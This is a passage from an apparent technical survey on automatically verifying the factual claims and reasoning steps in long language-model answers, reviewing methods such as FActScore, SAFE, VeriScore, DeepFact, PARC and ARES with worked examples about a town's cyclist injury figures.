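Claimify's 99% for entailment is no better than VeriScore's, and it's only approximate because GPT-4o judged the claims. GPT-4o's labels differed from the researchers' on five of the 80 claims they labelled by hand. Three of those five were claims that GPT-4o accepted but the text didn't entail, such as one that placed the Eiffel Tower's critics at the 1889 World's Fair.

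Claimify's main advantage is coverage. VeriScore misses almost half of the verifiable information, so any errors in what it misses would go unchecked. But the coverage figures exclude the sentences that Claimify rejected as ambiguous, so they don't measure how much verifiable information it loses by rejecting them. The human labels also follow the researchers' definition of a factual claim, and one of the two researchers settled most disagreements.

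The context test matters most for premise (2), and extractors differ little on it. With Google Search, 11.5% of Claimify's claims got a different verdict once the missing context was added, though some of these changes may be noise from running two separate searches. In another 7.9% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the claim without context did not support the claim with context. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass because of a page about a building designer, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy.

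### Claims that resist isolation

Some claims can't be made both short and self-contained. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. As with "because", checking the victory and the reputation separately leaves the link between them unchecked. Another of their examples is the claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world. A reader would probably have to infer that from many documents rather than find it on a single page.

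Even a claim that looks complete can depend on the claims around it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that turns each claim into a question and checks whether a model answers it consistently. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is hard to turn into a good question. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The original sentence listed all her professions, so it can be turned into a question with one complete answer.

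Claims about a pattern in the surrounding evidence are harder still to check on their own. Suppose a longer reply gave injury figures for each of the town's districts and then said, "The evidence is consistent across districts." Naming the town and the years would make this sentence understandable, but a verifier would still need all the figures to judge it, including any that the reply left out. Copying every figure into the claim would reproduce most of the reply. Without the figures, the verifier can only search for a source that makes the same claim.

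Premise (2) therefore holds reasonably well for claims about names, dates and counts if the extractor is given the surrounding text. Most of these experiments used models from 2024, and newer models probably resolve references better. Better rewriting won't help with advice, which no evidence settles directly, or with claims about how pieces of evidence fit together. When such a claim depends on its surroundings, the practical option is to show the verifier the surrounding text, as DnDScore does on a small scale. But the verifier is then no longer judging the claim alone, and its task gets closer to judging the whole answer as the claim requires more context.

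## Checking a claim against evidence

Premise (3) is that a reliable check exists for each claim and each step. Checking a factual claim means finding evidence outside the answer and comparing the claim with it. Automatic systems do this fairly well when a single page states the fact plainly. They do much worse on research reports, where the evidence is technical, spread over many sources and sometimes conflicting.

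### Support and truth

A verdict describes how a claim relates to a particular body of evidence. If a verifier has only the town's list of cyclist injuries, and a clerk entered one injury under the wrong street, the verifier could accept a false claim about where that injury happened.

| Claim | What the list contains | Verdict | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town had 40 injuries to cyclists in 2023. | 40 entries for 2023 | Supported | Yes |
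| Two cyclists had injuries on Hill Road in 2023. | Two entries for Hill Road, one of them a clerk's mistake | Supported | No |
| The town had 45 injuries to cyclists in 2022. | 50 entries for 2022 | Contradicted | No |
| Cycle trips in the town fell from 2022 to 2023. | Nothing about trips | Not mentioned | Yes |

Many systems merge "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into a single label, "unsupported". This loses information, because a contradicted claim is probably an error, while an unmentioned one may only need a wider search. Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. For 13 of them, a single sentence contradicted the claim. For another seven, the annotators mostly relied on the lack of a mention, such as a film's page not naming an actress who had supposedly appeared in it. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two verdicts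 separate and adds a third for conflicting evidence.

### From query to verdict

A check usually has four steps. For the claim that the town had 40 injuries to cyclists in 2023, they might go as follows:

1. **Query.** The system turns the claim into a search query, or simply searches for the claim itself.
2. **Retrieval.** A search engine or document collection returns pages, and the system selects passages from them. These might include the town's injury records, but also national figures or a news story about a different town.
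3. **Reading.** A model receives the claim and the selected passages.
4. **Verdict.** The model chooses a label, or searches again if the system allows it.

Retrieval caused most of the failures that Min and colleagues found in one of their automatic checkers. In 21 of 30 wrong verdicts, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim. In five cases, other passages distracted the model, and in only one did it misjudge the claim despite having the right passage. Models can also rely on their own assumptions. Wikipedia describes the architect Samuel Oboh as Canadian, but several versions of the checker, including one with retrieval, accepted a claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name.

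### FActScore and its biographies

This way of checking long model-written answers started with FActScore. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen to cover different regions and levels of fame. They picked biographies because these mostly contain specific facts, and used Wikipedia as the reference because it covers people well and rarely contradicts itself. Human annotators corrected a model's split of each biography into claims, and a separate group with fact-checking experience compared the claims with Wikipedia. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data to measure agreement.

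| System | Claims per biography | Annotator agreement | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 96% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 90% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 88% | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI could search the web, so it could have scored 100% by copying from the right Wikipedia page. All three systems did worse on lesser-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the most obscure.

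The score depends on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The first assumption sometimes failed even for biographies. About 70% of the disagreements between annotators were over claims that were debatable, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who had produced one music video, "was a producer". The third assumption also failed in at least one case, where Wikipedia gave two starting years for the politician Tim Fischer's term as an ambassador.

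Gaps in Wikipedia also affected the scores. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three, including the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir. That error is small for a score meant to compare systems, but a wholly accurate biography of an obscure person could still score poorly.

### Why a good average can hide bad verdicts

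Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built automatic checkers. These retrieve five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and ask a language model whether the claim is true or false. One version adds a test that hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is given the Wikipedia text. This version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the automatic and human averages, not the share of wrong verdicts.

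Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported. A checker wrongly rejects 10 of those 60 and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 40. Although 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, it reports the correct score of 60% because the two kinds of error cancel out.

Min and colleagues' results show this. The last column of the next table gives the F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which is high only if the checker finds most of them and rarely flags supported ones.

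| Biographies by | Checker | Error in the average (points) | F1 for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | LLaMA with both tests | 1.4 | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 | 87.5% |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA with both tests | 0.4 | 70.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT with retrieval | 6.8 | 80.2% |
| PerplexityAI | LLaMA with both tests | 9.9 | 53.3% |
| PerplexityAI | ChatGPT with retrieval | 0.8 | 65.8% |

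On the first two sets of biographies, the checker with the more accurate average was worse at judging individual claims. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so its mistakes raised the average instead of cancelling out. The error also stays below 2% only if one picks the better checker for each system, which requires human labels.

The choice of checker matters even when the ranking of systems is stable. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) reran the method using open models for both splitting and checking. Their scores for ten language models correlated above 0.99 with the original scores, but GPT-4 scored 50%, compared with 73% and 60% from the two original checkers. A stable ranking may be enough for comparing models, but a supervisor deciding whether to accept a single answer needs the individual verdicts to be right.

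### Web search and its cost

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends Google a series of queries for each claim and judges the claim from the returned snippets. It can therefore check answers on almost any subject, and could in principle find facts that Wikipedia lacks, such as Wardere's memoir.

Wan and colleagues tested SAFE by having people judge the same 400 model-written answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, combining the share of supported claims with the number of claims. SAFE rated the answers higher than people did, with an average score of 0.96 compared with 0.79 from the human labels. Some of the gap comes from extraction, because SAFE's number of claims differed from the annotators' by an average of 14 per answer.

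Checking claims one by one also takes a lot of time and computation. VeriScore finds about 23 claims in a typical answer of 14 sentences. Processing that answer takes about 100 seconds and 60 calls (14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls for the verdicts). Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and check all the claims in one pass. Their system runs a search for each sentence of the answer before extracting any claims, then gives the model the whole answer with about 186 search snippets. They report a speedup of 6.6 times, although their average times (104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for their system) imply about 4.5.

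VeriFastScore's overall scores for 12 language models had a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore's. The two systems agreed less on individual claims. VeriFastScore missed 15% of the claims VeriScore extracted, and it gave a different verdict on about a fifth of the claims both extracted. VeriFastScore was also trained on VeriScore's labels, so it may have learned VeriScore's mistakes.

FaStfact saves time by checking easy claims from the model's memory. The model gives a verdict on each claim as it extracts it. If the verdict is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability, FaStfact skips the search. Otherwise it downloads whole web pages and retrieves the most relevant parts. These pages average about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for a search snippet. FaStfact uses about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE.

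Checking from memory is risky because the model may share the writer's mistakes. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own biographies without any retrieved text, it accepted 90% of the claims, while annotators found only 58% supported. FaStfact's probability threshold should catch some of these errors, but a confident model can still be wrong. A claim that passes this way also isn't "supported" in the usual sense, because the model didn't check it against evidence.

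On average, FaStfact's score was only 0.01 below the score from human labels. But it scored biographies about 0.16 too high and answers to open-ended questions about 0.11 too low, so again the errors partly cancelled out. Wan and colleagues also count how many of FaStfact's claims annotators removed, revised or left unchanged. This suggests that the annotators started from FaStfact's output, which would favour it over the other systems.

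### Research reports

These systems were designed mostly for simple facts. A claim in a research report might depend on the methods section of one paper and a table in another, and an expert may need hours to check it. *DeepFact*, by Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough test so far of how well people and automatic verifiers check such claims.

Unaided experts in that study were only 60.8% accurate, but Huang and colleagues measured this on 143 claims with known answers, hidden among the claims the experts were labelling. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of the 143, such as an invented reference, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The experts therefore lost most of their marks by accepting plausible sentences with planted errors, and the 60.8% is not an estimate of how often they would be right about an ordinary report.

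Because expert labels were this unreliable, Huang and colleagues made their benchmark's labels revisable. A verifier that disagrees with a label must submit its own verdict with evidence and reasons. An auditor compares this case with the reasoning behind the current label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The verifier then receives a score based on the updated labels.

In the first round of audits, experts corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing an AI agent's correct verdict, and the agent misled them on 2.8%. But when the expert and the agent were both wrong, on 11.2% of the claims, no expert found the error. Auditing works when the expert or the agent has noticed the problem, so it offers less protection against mistakes that people and models share. Later rounds used stronger agents and showed the experts the same claims again, so the eventual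 90.9% is not due only to their skill as auditors.

Huang and colleagues then tested existing verifiers on 621 sentences from 15 reports. All the systems in the table used GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that they adapted to check claims, and DeepFact-Eval is their own verifier.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences that it accepted | Accepted sentences that were supported |
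|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

Roughly 60% of the sentences were supported, so a system that accepted everything would have beaten SAFE and VeriScore. Both read only short snippets and tend to reject a claim when the search finds nothing useful. The comparison was also harsh on them because they split each sentence into claims, and one failed claim failed the whole sentence. GPT-Researcher erred the other way, accepting almost every supported sentence but also many whose sources were merely on the same topic.

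DeepFact-Eval, the best-performing verifier in this comparison, reads the full report for context, searches broadly and summarises the documents it finds. It then uses specific questions to search each document for details that the summary may have left out, and looks for more documents if it needs more evidence. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. Unlike decompose-then-verify methods, it doesn't split sentences into claims, because Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid errors from splitting.

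Its lead warrants caution because DeepFact-Eval was one of the agents whose arguments the experts audited, and so helped shape the labels it was later scored on. On older datasets, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact (a collection of scientific claims) but only 55% of those in ExpertQA (a collection of expert-judged answers). After re-examining the disagreements, Huang and colleagues put its accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%. But they didn't re-examine cases where the verifier and the dataset agreed, so their review could raise its score but not lower it.

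It's also expensive, at about $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1. Some reports contain hundreds of checkable statements, so a full check could cost hundreds of dollars. Checking ten related sentences together reduced the cost to $0.21 each, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

Premise (3) therefore holds better for simple facts than for the claims that make a research report worth reading. Newer models will probably do better than GPT-4.1.

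### Whether the citation supports the claim

Research systems usually cite their sources, so it takes less work to open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* applies this test to 100 reports from each of four commercial systems from 2025, with a language model as the judge. It reports the share of citations that fully support their claim and an average support score. The other two columns below follow from these two figures.

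| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system had the most citations that fully supported the claim, and also the most that didn't support it at all. Many of Gemini's citations supported only part of the claim. Which flaw is worse depends on the reader. Someone who opens the source will quickly notice a useless citation, but may overlook that a relevant page leaves out one detail.

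Whether a citation supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If the cycle-lane reply cited a bus timetable for the opening date of the lanes, the date would still be right. If the town's press office had published the mistaken 25% figure, a citation to its press release would fully support a false claim. The presence of a citation is an even weaker sign that a claim is true. In Min and colleagues' data from PerplexityAI, 36.0% of supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of unsupported ones.

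*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates investment reports and counts claims missing from the cited sources separately from claims that can't be verified externally. Forecasts need a different test, since no citation can show that a forecast will come true. The paper compares them with the companies' later results. The revenue forecasts of four AI research agents were off by 19% to 25% on average, versus 11% for analysts at one financial firm.

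A source can also be accurate and still not justify the claim. SciFact labels the statement "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported, based on a Swedish study of about 3,000 women that found no convincing link between breast cancer and common variants of the CHEK2 gene. But a rare mutation of the gene appeared in 0.7% of the cancer patients and 0.4% of the other women, and clinical geneticists treat some CHEK2 mutations as raising the risk. The evidence supports a claim about common variants, not about the gene as a whole. Huang and colleagues' definition of "supported" guards against this by requiring evidence for every part of a sentence and no contradiction from an equally credible source.

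Their definition still leaves room for judgement when the evidence changes. Another SciFact claim is that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The original study found no increase, but later research with longer follow-up found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. That is a broader outcome than serious events, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether it refutes the claim. Verdicts on claims like this need a date and a record of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues' benchmark has both, with versioned labels and a rationale for each one.

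## Checking whether a step follows from its premises

Premise (3) also requires a reliable check on the steps that connect the claims. The verifier assumes the premises are true and checks only whether the conclusion follows from them. Language models do this fairly well when a step is short and its premises are stated explicitly, but much worse when the step builds on an earlier mistake.

### Validity and soundness

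An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "The town had 100 injuries in 2022 and 50 in 2023, so injuries halved" is valid but unsound, because the real counts were 50 and 40.

An unsound argument can still reach a true conclusion. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) give an example in which ChatGPT was asked how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on an even number twice in a row. ChatGPT put the two probabilities at 1/3 and 1/12, but they are 1/2 and 1/4. Both pairs differ by 1/4, so a valid subtraction gave the right answer from two false premises.

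Formal logic uses the strict standard of validity. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on proofs in a small logical language, where a program can check every step. Language-inference models use a looser standard, entailment. Under the guidelines collected in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), entailment includes inferences that are very probable and inferences that use common knowledge, such as that a country's president is one of its citizens. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) traces this sense of entailment to work by Dagan and colleagues in 2005.

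The looser standard suits ordinary prose, which rarely states every premise. But a typical reader who learns that injuries fell in the year the lanes opened might well infer that the lanes made cycling safer. A verifier that imitates typical readers could therefore accept this inference, which is the step in the cycle-lane reply that most needs questioning.

### A small premise graph

A premise graph records which statements each step relies on, with an arrow from each premise to the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a longer reply about the town contains these invented statements:

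| Statement | Rests on | Does it follow? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The town had 50 injuries to cyclists in 2022. | Town records | – | Yes |
| B. The town had 40 injuries to cyclists in 2023. | Town records | – | Yes |
| C. The town's target was a fall of at least 22%. | Town plan | – | Yes |
| D. Injuries fell by 25%. | A and B | No | No (20%) |
| E. The town met its target. | C and D | Yes | No |
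| F. The neighbouring town had 60 injuries to cyclists in 2023. | Neighbour's records | – | No (35) |
| G. The town had fewer injuries than its neighbour in 2023. | B and F | Yes | No |

F is a false premise and D is an invalid step. E is a valid step, because a fall of 25% would have met the target, but it inherits D's error. G likewise inherits the false figure in F. The graph also shows which steps each mistake affects. For example, correcting F would change G but not E.

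Many datasets avoid labeling steps like E. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first mistake, because a correct calculation from a wrong number has no clear label. This keeps the labels unambiguous, but a supervisor who stopped reading at D would miss the unrelated error in F.

### Facts and inferences in the same answer

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset for testing verifiers on both facts and inferences. Its main part contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three language models. Annotators labelled each step as relying on outside knowledge, earlier steps or both. They compared the factual content with Wikipedia passages, and judged separately whether each inference followed from the question and the earlier steps. When a step contained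 both a factual claim and an inference, they judged each as if the other were correct.

In one example, an answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the comparison still counts as logically correct.

The models that wrote the answers were better at inference than at facts. Annotators judged 87.5% of the inferences correct, but found full support for only 43.8% of the factual steps. The 43.8% figure probably understates the models' factual accuracy, since 21 of 40 unsupported steps that the researchers examined were true.

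Verifiers, by contrast, were worse at checking inferences than factual steps. The best prompted model, PaLM 2, had a macro-F1 of 85.9% on whether a passage supported a factual step and 77.6% on whether an inference followed. A specialised language-inference model scored highest on factual steps, at 88.4%, but only 47.3% on inferences. It rejected too many inferences, while the prompted models accepted too many. No model scored above 65% at identifying a step's type, which determines how the step should be checked.

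People found the task difficult too. Annotators' agreement was 0.46 for inferences and 0.49 for factual steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers because annotators disagreed too much about at least one step.

### Keeping only the premises in view

Irrelevant text may be one reason inferences are hard to judge. When Ling and colleagues asked ChatGPT to review whole solutions at once, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. They designed a format called Natural Program to break the review into smaller checks. The writer first numbers the facts in the question, then begins each step with the numbers of the statements it uses, which should be no more than the step needs. The verifier sees one step at a time, with only those statements, and a solution passes if every step passes.

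The test used six datasets, with 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions from each. Average accuracy rose from 52% to 69%, and the verifier caught 54% of the flawed solutions while accepting 85% of the valid ones. However, that comparison also changed how the solutions were written and which examples the prompt contained. When only the number of earlier statements given to the verifier varied, accuracy was 57% with all of them and 69% with the minimal ones. Without a worked example of a check, accuracy was 53% even with minimal premises, so the example mattered at least as much.

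*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) gives each step numerical scores for correctness and informativeness. For correctness, a language-inference model estimates the probability that the premises within the step entail its conclusion. A second correctness test checks whether the conclusion contradicts anything stated earlier. Informativeness is the gain in the log probability that a model assigns to the final answer after reading the step. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. The gain should be almost zero for a step that repeats an earlier one. For each property, the whole solution gets the score of its worst step.

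The informativeness score uses the solution's own answer, so a faulty step can score well by making a wrong answer more likely. The contradiction test compares statements in pairs, so it can miss contradictions that involve more than two statements. For example, "Injuries fell by 25%" is consistent with either "50 injuries in 2022" or "40 injuries in 2023" alone, but it contradicts the two together, which imply a 20% fall.

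In short science explanations with planted errors, the correctness scores correlated at 0.89 with the presence of invented content, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier method. Real model-written solutions were much harder to score. On school mathematics problems, the correlation with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.36, up from 0.28.

### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program needs the writer to cooperate by listing its premises. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, recover the premises from an ordinary solution. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, and from which nothing can be removed without making it unverifiable. Their method, PARC, has three stages:

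1. A model reads the solution up to a given step and lists that step's premises.
2. A model checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, then checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is faulty, the program labels it an accumulation error, meaning an inherited one.

In the town's premise graph, PARC should mark D as an error and E as an accumulation error.

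Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. Some solutions had right answers, some had wrong answers, and some were copies of the right ones into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. When the researchers manually reviewed 71 samples, they disagreed with o1-preview's premises in four and its error labels in five. The table shows the share of steps that each of two models labelled correctly in wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

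| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it identified | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises it identified | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The large improvement on inherited errors doesn't mean that the models got better at recognising them. With PARC, a model no longer has to decide for itself that a step is fine except for a faulty premise. It only has to find the original mistake, and the program labels the steps that depend on it. If the model misses that mistake, the later steps pass as well.

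Planted errors were also easier to find than natural ones. On the same dataset, GPT-4o with PARC labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, and 65.2% in solutions that were wrong to begin with. Results based only on planted errors, like the 0.89 correlation above, probably make a verifier look better than it is.

### When earlier steps are uncertain

PARC treats every earlier step as either right or wrong, although a verifier is often unsure. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ARES that carries this uncertainty forward. It distinguishes base claims, which come from the question or its context, from derived claims, which the model infers. In ARES, a step is sound if it follows from the base claims without relying on a faulty step. ARES doesn't check the base claims against evidence,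 so a sound step can still be factually wrong.

The score of the k-th derived claim, c_k, is

τ_k = Σ_α Pr(α) × E(C(α), c_k)

Here α is one possible selection of the earlier claims, C(α) is the set of claims in that selection, and E is a model's estimate of the probability that those claims entail c_k. A base claim enters the selection with a preset probability, and a derived claim enters with the probability that the claims already selected entail it. The score is therefore the average of E over all possible selections, weighted by their probability, so doubtful claims count for less.

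To see how this works, take A, B and C from the premise graph as certain base claims, and add a fourth, that towns which meet their target qualify for a grant. The reply draws three conclusions, and all the probabilities here are invented:

- **Step 1: "Injuries fell by 25%."** The model gives this a 0.10 probability of following from the base claims, so τ₁ = 0.10.
- **Step 2: "The town met its target."** This has a probability of 0.95 if step 1 is in the selection and 0.05 if it isn't. The score is τ₂ = 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14.
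- **Step 3: "The town qualifies for the grant."** Steps 1 and 2 can each be in or out, which gives four selections.

| Steps selected | Probability of the selection | Probability that step 3 follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.90 | 0.086 |
| 1 only | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 2 only | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.041 |
| Neither | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.05 | 0.043 |

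The products add up to τ₃ ≈ 0.17. A verifier that treated every earlier step as true would have scored step 2 at 0.95 and step 3 at 0.90. ARES scores all three steps low, so a suitable threshold would flag them all.

The number of selections doubles with every uncertain claim, so ARES estimates the score from random samples. With ten steps, 265 samples are enough to keep every estimate within 0.1 of the exact τ with 90% probability. The ARES paper calls this a certified guarantee, but it covers only sampling error. If the entailment model wrongly gave step 1 a probability of 0.9, more samples would only estimate the wrong score more precisely.

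The researchers compared ARES with simpler ways of using the same model, GPT-4o-mini, on four datasets. PRMBench contains original and altered reasoning steps, and DeltaBench contains long model-written reasoning. The other two datasets are artificial, and in these the researchers removed a logical rule or part of a recipe so that later steps would inherit an error. The scores are macro-F1.

| What the verifier relies on | PRMBench | DeltaBench | Logic chains | Recipes |
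|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier claims, weighted by probability (ARES) | 64.0% | 70.8% | 90.3% | 63.3% |
| All earlier claims | 59.6% | 69.9% | 49.1% | 42.8% |
| Base claims only | 48.4% | 59.4% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| The whole chain, judged at once | 64.3% | 38.1% | 62.8% | 53.0% |

ARES has a big lead on the logic chains. In one of them, a step uses a rule that doesn't exist to get from AZ to SG, and the next step uses a real rule to get from SG to C6. A verifier that trusts the first step accepts the second. But on PRMBench, judging the whole chain at once did as well as ARES, and on DeltaBench, ARES's lead over a method that trusts all earlier claims is too small to mean much. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES fell behind simpler methods on both datasets. You et al. explain that natural datasets contain few inherited errors, and that these errors aren't always labeled. ARES clearly solves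 the problem it was built for, but these results don't show how often that problem arises in practice.

### The cost of hiding context

In strict logic, adding a premise cannot make a valid step invalid. A perfect verifier would therefore be just as accurate if it saw the whole answer, and hiding context helps only because irrelevant text makes real models less accurate. But hiding a premise that the step needs can make a valid step look invalid.

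Ling and colleagues describe a problem in which 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, so the step failed the check. They count this as a success because the citation was wrong, but it's a false alarm for someone who only wants to know how much it rained. Filtering out solutions that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because it discarded correct answers like this one.

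Recovering premises automatically carries the same risk. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school mathematics solutions and 90% in competition mathematics solutions. A model with an independent 95% chance of finding each premise would find every premise in a 20-premise solution only 36% of the time. PARC rejected more good steps than the baseline. In competition mathematics solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% with the baseline to 77.9% with PARC, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

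Missing premises may not be the main cause, though. In wrong solutions to school problems, Llama recognised 88.8% of correct steps using the premises it had found and 90.2% using the reference premises, both well below the 96.8% it recognised with the full context. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models tend to call a step correct when they see the full context, and that narrowing the context weakens this bias. This would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

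Some steps have no irrelevant context to hide. In one of the six datasets in the Natural Program study, the task is to join the last letters of several words. Each step depends on everything before it, and the check caught only 6% of the flawed solutions.

Hiding context is riskier for arguments that are not strictly deductive, because new information can weaken their conclusions. Suppose the cycle-lane reply had mentioned in its first paragraph that trips fell by 30%, but cited only the injury counts for its conclusion. A verifier that saw only the counts would miss the best reason to doubt that cycling had become safer. For arguments like this, it seems safer to show the verifier every earlier claim that has passed. *NCV* (2025) does this when the links between steps are unclear.

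Those links are also harder to recover from the long reasoning of newer models, which often backtrack and revise earlier steps. *LCoT-GV* (2026) uses language-inference models to find the links. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used PARC's method with GPT-5 on 13 long reasoning traces, then added fact-checking and a logical solver. Their system found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for a plain prompt to the same model. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained an error, compared with 43% for the plain prompt. Even a minor unstated assumption could trigger a flag. Steps without support were also the most common failure in *VeriCoT* (2025), a related system. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a person reviews each flag. Without that review, the system would reject a lot of good reasoning.

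### Shared blind spots

A verifier can share the writer's mistakes about steps as well as facts, because it is often the same model or one trained similarly. Ling and colleagues give an example of an error their method can't catch. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. ChatGPT converted the quarters into 250 pennies and began with 267 pennies. That step follows if "pennies" means an amount of money instead of a type of coin, so a verifier that reads the word the same way will accept it.

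A separate check on whether the reasoning fits the question might help. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) includes one for systems that answer questions by searching. It compares each step with the question and the retrieved evidence, and checks whether the evidence covers the question. But a verifier that misreads the question in the same way as the writer could still miss the mistake.

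Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing an invalid step that they reject when given the same inference on its own. This supports checking steps one at a time, at least in formal logic, where the wording is unambiguous.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) tested self-checking on ordinary questions. Falcon 40B, an open model, wrote 40 solutions to each problem and then judged its own steps. Using those judgements to choose a solution gave 45.9% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 40.5% for choosing the solution the model rated most probable. Self-checking was more accurate on six of nine datasets and less accurate on the other three. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from a program that recalculated the sums. The logic check was weak because it tested only whether a step contradicted earlier ones. For example,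 "The lanes have made cycling safer" would pass because it contradicts nothing else in the cycle-lane reply.

Self-checking therefore works best on slips, which are mistakes made while writing out something the model can otherwise get right. It offers much less protection when the model has misinterpreted the question or learned something false. A different model could catch those errors, but only if it doesn't make them too.

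## Sending claims to calculators, code and solvers

A computer program can check some claims more reliably than a model or a person can. A calculator returns the same percentage however plausible the surrounding text sounds. But these programs can't interpret ordinary sentences, so a language model usually has to work out what they should calculate or prove. For these claims, premise (3) depends on the model getting that right.

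### Choosing a tool for each claim

Routing is the decision about how to check a particular claim. A full check that uses a tool has five steps:

1. Classify the claim, for example as a fact, a calculation or the application of a rule.
2. Choose a tool for that type of claim.
3. Translate the claim into input that the tool can process.
4. Run the tool.
5. Translate the result back into a verdict on the claim.

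For a longer reply about the town, the first two steps might give these results:

| Claim | Type | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| The town opened 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023. | Fact about the world | Search of the town's records |
| Injuries to cyclists fell by 25%. | Calculation | Calculator |
| Twelve of the 40 injuries in 2023 happened on main roads. | Count | Code that reads the injury records |
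| The town qualifies for a safety award. | Application of a rule | Logic solver |
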